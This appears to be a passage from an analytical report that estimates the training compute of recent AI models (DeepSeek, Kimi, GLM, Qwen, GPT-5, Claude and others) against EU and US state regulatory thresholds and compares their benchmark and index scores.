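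Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the US state threshold and more than a hundred times the compute used for V3. It scores 2.2 points higher than V3, with intervals that mostly overlap, and 0.6 points lower than R1. R1 is a reasoning model, while the version of Grok 3 tested here answers directly, so part of R1's score comes from using more computation for each answer. V3 also answers directly, which makes it the fairer comparison, and the difference between its score and Grok 3's is too small to say with confidence that Grok 3 is more capable.

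This comparison does not show that a hundredfold increase in compute has no benefit. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, so the comparison may reflect xAI's inefficient use of compute as well as DeepSeek's efficient use. The figure for Grok 3's training compute is also an outside estimate, but it would have to be more than four times too high for the true figure to fall below 10^26 FLOP.

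The index puts o1 three points ahead of R1, while DeepSeek's table showed the two reasoning models about level. Their intervals on the index overlap only slightly, so R1 was probably a little behind o1, which was the best model on the index when R1 appeared. Whether R1 was close enough to meet the AI Act's test of matching the most advanced models is a legal question. These benchmarks also don't measure dangerous skills directly, but there are separate safety tests of DeepSeek's models for that.

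### The same base in V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek kept using V3's base model for the rest of 2025. In May it released a new version of R1, which scores 141.7 on the same edition of the index (interval 138.4 to 143.3). V3.1 followed in August with 138.5 (134.4 to 143.8), and V3.2 in December with 144.6 (141.4 to 146.7). V3.2 is about eight points above the V3 of March 2025, and their intervals do not overlap. Part of the gain comes from reasoning, since V3.1 and V3.2 can work through long intermediate steps, which V3 does not do in the same way. V3.2 scores about as high as Claude Opus 4 (143.1), Anthropic's strongest model of May 2025.

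DeepSeek used the added compute to continue pretraining the old base on more text and to do much more post-training. Post-training the original V3 took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of pretraining, partly because V3 learned to reason by imitating answers from an early model of the R1 series. The share was 5.5% for R1, and DeepSeek says it was more than 10% for V3.2.

The EU guidelines count these additions on top of V3's original total. Each additional trillion tokens of pretraining adds 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding attention. If the later versions used two trillion more tokens and post-training compute equaled 20% of all pretraining compute, both generous assumptions, the total would be 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

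DeepSeek's phrase "more than 10%" sets no upper limit on V3.2's post-training compute. On the same assumption about tokens, V3.2 would have reached 10^25 FLOP only if post-training had used about 1.7 times as much compute as all the pretraining. DeepSeek is unlikely to have described 170% as "more than 10%", so V3.2 is very probably below the EU threshold. That conclusion can't be drawn for the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because its training compute is much less certain.

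Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, leads that edition of the index with 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4), more than nine points ahead of V3.2. R1 was three points behind the leader when it came out. DeepSeek improved its old base model enough to outscore every model of early 2025, probably without approaching the EU threshold, but its gap to the leading developers widened over the same months.

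## Other capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP

Most of the other strong models below the EU threshold also come from Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters: Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), and MiniMax. OpenAI has also released one. Nearly all are sparse mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, so their total parameter count is a poor guide to their training compute.

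### The models and their inputs

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, as its name indicates. Alibaba reports 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens and 32.6 billion active parameters for Kimi K2, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) covers its successor. The GLM figures come from *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, except for GLM-4.5's 23 trillion tokens, which come from *GLM-5 Scales Up*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

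The scores below come from Epoch AI's index as of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together when new results arrive, so scores move a little between editions. For example, V3.2 scores 146.5 here but scored 144.6 in the December 2025 edition.

| Model | Developer, release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Calculated FLOP | ECI (90% interval) | Source of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
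| Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking | Alibaba, July 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | Alibaba |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 5.1 billion | unknown | below 4 × 10^24, from chip time | 140.7 (135.9–143.5) | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, November 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai, December 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion or more | 4.4 × 10^24 or more | 143.9 (141.6–145.7) | *GLM-5*, *GLM-5 Scales Up*; assumes GLM-4.5's base |
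| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 32.6 billion | 31.2 trillion | 6.1 × 10^24 | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) | *Kimi K2*, *Kimi K2.5* |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 146.2 (144.5–147.9) | *GLM-5* |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax, February 2026 | 10 billion | unknown | below 10^25 up to 167 trillion tokens | 146.8 (140.2–147.9) | MiniMax |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Alibaba, February 2026 | 17 billion | unknown | below 10^25 up to 98 trillion tokens | 147.2 (145.1–148.2) | model name |
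| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Alibaba, April 2026 | 3 billion | unknown | below 10^25 up to 556 trillion tokens | 145.0 (142.1–148.1) | model name |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, April 2026 | 32.6 billion | 31.2 trillion or more | 6.1 × 10^24 or more | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | assumes K2.5's base |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, June 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion or more | 6.8 × 10^24 or more | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | assumes GLM-5's base |
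| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (31 July version) | DeepSeek, July 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion or more | 2.5 × 10^24 or more | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | The Decoder, for the April version |

Except for gpt-oss-120b, the compute figures leave out attention and post-training. These developers don't report FLOP for post-training. The omissions could matter for the four models at 6 or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but they don't matter much for a model at a quarter of the threshold.

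### Kimi K2.5, stage by stage

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 from a checkpoint taken near the end of K2's pretraining, continuing with "additional 15T vision-text tokens", so K2.5's parameters are the product of both runs. Using only the roughly 15 trillion tokens of joint pretraining described in K2.5's technical report, the formula gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the correct total.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
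|---|---|---|
| K2's pretraining, nearly complete | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the image encoder | 1 trillion | about 1 × 10^22 |
| Joint pretraining on text and images | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Mid-training on better data and longer texts | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Sum | | 6.1 × 10^24 |

The second row shows why adding up tokens isn't enough to estimate compute. The image encoder is a small network of roughly 400 million parameters that turns pictures into something the language model can process. Moonshot trained it while it was attached to a small language model with 3 billion active parameters, which stayed fixed. Training still passes the error back through the fixed parameters to the encoder but computes no corrections for them, so each requires four operations per token instead of six. Training on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or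 0.2% of the total.

Attention requires additional compute. K2 has as many layers as V3 but half as many attention heads (the units that compare tokens), so it should need about half of V3's 28 billion operations per token for attention at the usual training length of 4,096 tokens. Attention compute per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, and Moonshot used texts of up to 262,144 tokens for the last 200 billion tokens of training. If every text filled the available length, attention would add 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP and bring K2.5's total to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

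The EU threshold also counts compute used for private synthetic data and post-training. Moonshot had a language model rephrase part of K2's training text, but this probably added little, since a model of K2's size can generate a trillion tokens with 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Post-training compute is more uncertain. *Kimi K2.5* describes several rounds of reinforcement learning, on text, on images and on dividing a task among copies of the model, but doesn't give their compute. These rounds would have to use nearly half as much compute as all the earlier training to take K2.5 over 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek put V3.2's post-training at "more than 10%" of pretraining, so K2.5 is probably below the threshold, though much closer to it than V3.

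Because compute is summed across versions, a developer can extend the training of one base model only so far before crossing the threshold. K2 used 30% of the EU threshold, and K2.5 reached 61% with K2's compute included. Another round of the same size would bring the total to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the one after that would exceed 10^25. If Moonshot built K2.6 on K2.5, as K2.6's size of 1.1 trillion parameters suggests, it could have trained on 20 trillion more tokens before reaching 10^25. It is unlikely to have added that many, because it released K2.6 less than three months after K2.5. The count starts again from zero when a developer trains a new model from random parameters.

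Other companies can also train these models further. Cursor, which makes programming software, used K2.5 as the base for its coding model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three phases of further pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning. Cursor also tested three amounts of this pretraining on a smaller Qwen model and found that the extra pretraining improved results after reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's one-third rule, Cursor would become the provider of a new model once it had added about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP to K2.5. If it added 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined total would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although neither company would have used that much compute itself.

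### GLM-5 and the models with missing inputs

Of the models with published inputs, GLM-5 is the closest to the threshold. Z.ai trained it on 27 trillion tokens at ordinary length and then on 1.55 trillion more with texts of up to 32,000, 128,000 and finally 200,000 tokens. The formula gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If attention took as much compute per token as it did for V3, and again grew with length, it would add up to 1.5 × 10^24 and bring the total to 8.3 × 10^24. Z.ai introduced GLM-5's more efficient form of attention, which skips most pairs of tokens, only after these stages. The two estimates differ by less than the Commission's 30% margin. On the higher one, however, post-training equal to just a fifth of the earlier compute would take GLM-5 over the threshold, and the paper *GLM-5* mentions "very large-scale RL training". GLM-5 may well be below 10^25, but nobody outside Z.ai can be sure.

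The same doubt applies to GLM-5's successors. GLM-5.1 has 754 billion parameters and GLM-5 has 744 billion, so GLM-5.1 is most likely GLM-5's base model with further training, and GLM-5.2 may be too. By the simple formula, they would reach 10^25 FLOP after another 13 trillion tokens of training, or the equivalent in reinforcement learning. They gained almost six points on the index between February and June 2026, which shows how much a developer can improve a model after the main pretraining run.

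Some models have so few active parameters that their training compute can be placed below 10^25 FLOP without a token count. MiniMax describes its M2 series as having 10 billion active parameters. A model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP after 167 trillion tokens, more than four times the largest token count in the table. Qwen 3.5 Plus, with 17 billion, would need 98 trillion. Post-training could add some compute, but it is unlikely to close most of the gap to the threshold. MiniMax-M2.5's score has an interval almost eight points wide, so its rank among the others is much less certain than its compute.

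Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is a more extreme case. It activates 3 billion parameters per token, and if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens again, pretraining took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 6% of the EU threshold. It scores 145.0, about the same as Qwen3-235B Thinking, a far larger model released nine months earlier. Alibaba may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen models, whose training compute would not count toward this model's total.

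DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest score in the table and the lowest pretraining compute among the models whose token counts are known. The compute estimate is based on the April 2026 preview, while the score is for the 31 July version. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek post-trained the April models by first producing more than ten specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then training a single student model on all of them. The EU guidelines do not require a provider to count the training of such teacher models. Counting ten of them, each at 10% of V4-Flash's pretraining compute, would still bring the total to only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The July version would have reached the 10^25 threshold only if its additional training took three times the compute of the original pretraining. It is less clear whether the larger V4-Pro stayed below the threshold.

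The table omits two recent models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has no score in Epoch AI's data, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is newer than the data. Xiaomi reports that its earlier MiMo-V2-Flash has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but this doesn't establish how much compute the later Pro model used. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert asks how "such a small model" can match the leading public American ones, and whether the results are real. He thinks the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at building models and has worked on one line of them for longer than almost anyone.

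### gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It did not disclose the number of training tokens, but it reported that training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At the chips' 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that allows at most 7.5 × 10^24 operations, or between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10^24 at utilisations of 30% to 50%. Even the lower number looks high, since with 5.1 billion active parameters it corresponds to over 70 trillion tokens. Utilisation was probably lower, as it tends to be with very sparse models and in reinforcement learning.

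OpenAI also develops models above the thresholds, so the laws apply to the company whether or not they cover gpt-oss-120b. California's SB 53, for example, already requires OpenAI to have a framework for catastrophic risk. But the company does not have to apply the duties for covered models to gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and modify. By contrast, if all of Moonshot's or Z.ai's models stay below a threshold, that developer has none of those duties for any of its models.

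At 140.7, gpt-oss-120b is also the weakest model in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150.

### Against older models above the threshold

In the December 2025 edition of the index, Epoch AI gives Qwen3-235B Thinking 145.3 points and Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model of May 2025, has 143.1. Anthropic has not published Opus 4's training compute, but it was very probably above the EU threshold, since Opus 4 was a leading company's best model two years after GPT-4, which is estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The intervals overlap (Opus 4's runs from 139.8 to 145.1), so the two Chinese models were at least about as capable as Opus 4, but not clearly better. Qwen3 came out two months after Opus 4, and K2 Thinking six months after. In the later edition, K2 Thinking rises to 146.1 and Qwen3 falls to 144.8, and both remain ahead of Opus 4.

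The original version of Kimi K2 and the tested version of xAI's Grok 3 both answer directly, without long reasoning. In the older edition, K2 scores 140.4 and Grok 3 scores 138.7. K2 came out three months after Grok 3 and, if the outside estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 is right, used about 150 times less training compute.

By the summer of 2026 the overlap had become large. V4-Flash's central score of 154.4 is higher than that of every model released in 2025 except OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1). Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 129.0. The 10^25 presumption therefore includes a model 25 points weaker than one it leaves out, a gap equal to 20 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

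### Against the best model of the day

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the relevant comparison is with current models rather than last year's. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in the December edition, came out in the same month as K2 Thinking, which scored 8.9 points lower. The frontier has advanced by about 15 points a year since 2024, so that gap represents about seven months of progress. Qwen3 Thinking, an older model, was equally far behind.

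Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November, twelve days before Gemini 3 Pro came out, when the best model was GPT-5 Pro. The next table therefore compares each model with the best model available on its release date, using the September 2026 edition throughout.

| Model below 10^25 | Release | ECI | Best model that day | Shortfall | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
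| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| GLM-5 (probably below) | 11 February 2026 | 146.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models since September 2024, all the lags would be 7% longer.

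The gap between the leading model and the best models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has grown. DeepSeek-R1 was three points behind the leader in January 2025, the best models below the threshold were three to four points behind later that year, and in 2026 the gap has been seven points or more. This comparison covers only five models, and each score is uncertain by about two points, but the trend is hard to explain by chance alone. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI described the lag of open-weight developers as roughly constant, and noted that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. More compute seems to close part of the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, was about five points behind the leader in July 2026.

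Published figures for the lag of open-weight models look smaller. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months or 8 points since January 2026, and its earlier analysis found a lag of three months or 7 points. These averages include open models above the threshold. The figures in months and points also measure different things, since at 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points would equal more than six months. The points measure the distance to the leading model, while the months measure the time since a closed model first reached the same score, and the two diverge when progress comes in jumps. For example, when Kimi K2.6 was released on 20 April 2026, it was 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and five months had passed since Gemini 3 Pro first exceeded its score. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which increased the gap to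 10.7 points but left the lag in months unchanged.

### Developers' scores and independent tests

The index mixes scores that developers report with independent ones, and the two don't always agree. Z.ai compared GLM-5 with other models on eight benchmarks it chose, mainly of programming and of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). GLM-5's average score was about level with those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's. On the broader index, GLM-5 scores 146.2, below Opus 4.5 (150.0), Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) and GPT-5.2 (153.3), and its interval overlaps with none of theirs. Z.ai's claim may still be accurate for the tasks it selected, but it doesn't show that GLM-5 matches those models in general capability.

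Moonshot's comparison for K2.5 is less flattering to its own model, and closer to the index. These are some of the scores in *Kimi K2.5*, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96.1 | 92.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 87.6 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
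| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools (expert questions) | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 36.9 | 44.1 | 38.9 | 72.1 |

K2.5 leads in one row and is last in two. Factual questions are a weak point, as they were for V3 and R1, and Gemini 3 Pro answers nearly twice as many correctly. On the index, K2.5 is 1.8 points behind Opus 4.5, with overlapping intervals, and clearly behind the other two. It also uses more output tokens than Gemini 3 Pro to get its results, averaging 25,000 against 15,000 on AIME and 14,000 against 8,000 on GPQA Diamond. This extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, so it counts towards neither training threshold.

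Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far they trail the leaders. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. According to a summary by the software vendor Kimchi, the analysis covers 17 benchmarks, and open models trail by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Ihle notes that the private results may understate the abilities of Chinese models, because testers often run them through third-party hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty installations there can lower the scores. Hosting errors may explain some of the difference between the public and private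 results, but probably not all of it.

Other tests give both longer and shorter lags than the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The lag is shorter on a composite index run by the company Artificial Analysis, where yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matches a GPT-5.4 released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 scores more than four points higher than GLM-5.2, and the first closed model to exceed GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

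Users judge a model by whether it can do their work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for anything of economic value, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. This is compatible with a lag of six to ten months, because a model can be well behind the leader and still be good enough for tasks that needed the best model a year earlier.

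## Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 but less than 10^26 FLOP poses systemic risk, while the three US state laws do not treat it as a frontier model.

Many well-known models fall between the two thresholds. Epoch AI lists 33 models whose training probably took at least 10^25 FLOP and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Of these estimates, 23 lie between 1.0 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other two, for Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, are above 10^26.

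### Kimi K3's training compute

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its parameters later that month. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's 47-page report. The standard approximation gives

6 × (1.042 × 10^11) ≈ 6.25 × 10^11 FLOP per token

At that rate, a training run passes 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't give the number of training tokens, and neither does its model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, or the commentary. The best option is to try the token counts of similar models.

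| Assumed tokens | Model that used this many | K3's pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 31.2 trillion | Kimi K2.5, including K2's pretraining | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 36 trillion | Qwen3-235B | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 160 trillion | none known | 1.0 × 10^26 |

K3's training compute was very probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, most likely by a factor of about two. It would be below the threshold only if Moonshot used no more text than for K2. Even then, it would be just 3% below before counting attention and post-training, which would almost certainly make up the difference. A developer also has little reason to build a model with three times as many active parameters without training it on more data.

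K2's compute should not count towards this total. Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in 69 of K3's 93 layers, so it almost certainly trained K3 from scratch rather than from K2.5. The new mechanism keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them, so its compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Training on long texts should therefore have added proportionally less compute than it did for K2.5.

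The amount of compute used in post-training is also unknown. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into the final K3. The EU guidelines let a provider leave the training of such teachers out of its compute total. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which the model practises tasks) across training and evaluation, which suggests a great deal of reinforcement learning, but one can't convert a number of sandboxes into FLOP. If pretraining used 36 trillion tokens, post-training would have to take 3.4 times as much compute as pretraining to bring K3 to 10^26. The nearest disclosed figure is for DeepSeek's V3.2, whose post-training took "more than 10%" as much compute as its pretraining, so K3 is very probably below the US state threshold.

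If Moonshot offers K3 on the EU market, it has the duties of a systemic-risk provider unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal. Under the Commission's rule on modified models, a company that builds on K3 and cannot estimate K3's original compute becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model once it adds 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In the three American states, K3 does not make Moonshot a frontier developer.

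The same arithmetic puts Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, much closer to the 10^25 threshold. With 49 billion active parameters, its training would reach 10^25 FLOP after 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 340 trillion. With as many tokens as K2.5 (31.2 trillion), pretraining would take 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and post-training equal to a tenth of that would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25. With as many as Qwen3 (36 trillion), pretraining alone would take 1.06 × 10^25. Without a token count, nobody outside Mistral can tell whether the model exceeds the EU threshold, although it is safely below the American one. Epoch AI estimates that the much older Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the newer model may have used half as much compute.

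### Kimi K3 beside the closed models

Moonshot compared K3 with four closed models and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model probably trained with about 10^25 FLOP or less. These are some of the scores from Moonshot's model card, in per cent except for GDPval-AA.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
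| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 41.4 | – |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 46.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
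| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 49.5 | – |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work), Elo rating | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 | 1491 | 1510 |

Excluding vision tests, K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 benchmarks for which the card gives both models' scores, and higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 of 34. But Moonshot AI wrote in the launch post that K3's overall performance "still trails" both models, and it listed a noticeable gap in user experience among K3's limitations. The company's judgement is probably a better guide than a count of benchmarks, since many of K3's leads are smaller than a point. On Epoch AI's index, K3 was about five points behind the leader in July.

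Some of the comparisons are also unfair to the closed models, because they measure what a customer gets, which is less than what the underlying model can do. When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. This happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, so K3's seven-point lead there is weak evidence that it is the more capable model. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, which includes security tasks, OpenAI's safeguards stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 80 tasks.

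Small differences in the table are also unreliable. K3's score on APEX-Agents, a test of office tasks, was 37.6 in the launch post, below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the model card it was 41.0, above both. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 84.6 to 88.0 over the same days.

The GDPval-AA ratings come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, not from Moonshot. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5's 61-point lead over K3 means it would win about 59% of their direct comparisons, and K3 would win about 73% against GLM-5.2. K3 also beats GLM-5.2 on all 28 benchmarks for which the card lists scores for both. In this pair, the model with more training compute is clearly better. But K3 is only about three points ahead of the July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Epoch AI's index, even though V4-Flash's pretraining used about an eighth of K3's likely compute.

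### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5, the leading model at the time, on 7 August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost very little because post-training was still so small. Epoch AI estimates, roughly and from limited data, that a developer could now reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer can match a model that needed $200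 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires designing good training tasks and running many slow, expensive experiments. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were doing better at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

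OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, and Epoch AI's analysis contains no FLOP figure for GPT-5. Whether GPT-5 was below the US state threshold therefore depends partly on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, and two of Epoch AI's estimates conflict on that point.

Its list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, a figure inferred from benchmark scores. If that is right, GPT-5 used less than 6.4 × 10^25 and was well below 10^26. But in a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and remarked that it had better evidence for these numbers than for the FLOP. The hardware method turns them into compute as follows, using the range of utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining:

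| Chips and duration | At 15% utilisation | At 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 for 90 days | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 63,000 for 122 days (middle of both ranges) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 for 165 days | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |

On this evidence, GPT-4.5 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. At a utilisation of 25%, the middle row gives 1.6 × 10^26. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the US state threshold of 10^26 only if it used less than about three-fifths as much compute as GPT-4.5. That is quite plausible given the savings Epoch AI describes, but knowing only that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 isn't enough to establish it.

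Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's estimated compute, or 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. So for most of the period from 2023 to 2025, the most capable models in the world were probably between the two thresholds, and GPT-5 may well have continued the pattern.

OpenAI had enough chips to cross the American threshold. At 35% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 80 million H100-hours, or 33 days on 100,000 chips, and OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Continuing the old hundredfold trend would have been harder. He estimated in Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of those chips, and likely more, while OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its customers.

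Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The EU total would exclude GPT-5's experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs were used as training data. Epoch AI raises the possibility of such a larger model only in general terms.

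GPT-5's position is simpler under EU law if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which few would doubt. OpenAI released it five days after the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply, so it isn't covered by the transition period that older models, including GPT-4.5, have until August 2027.

### Claude 4 and Grok 3

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without disclosing their size or training data. Epoch AI estimates that training used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4. It labels both estimates "speculative", the lowest of its three confidence grades.

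Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on comparisons with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4, so it almost certainly used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it might be comparable with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the biggest models of early 2025.

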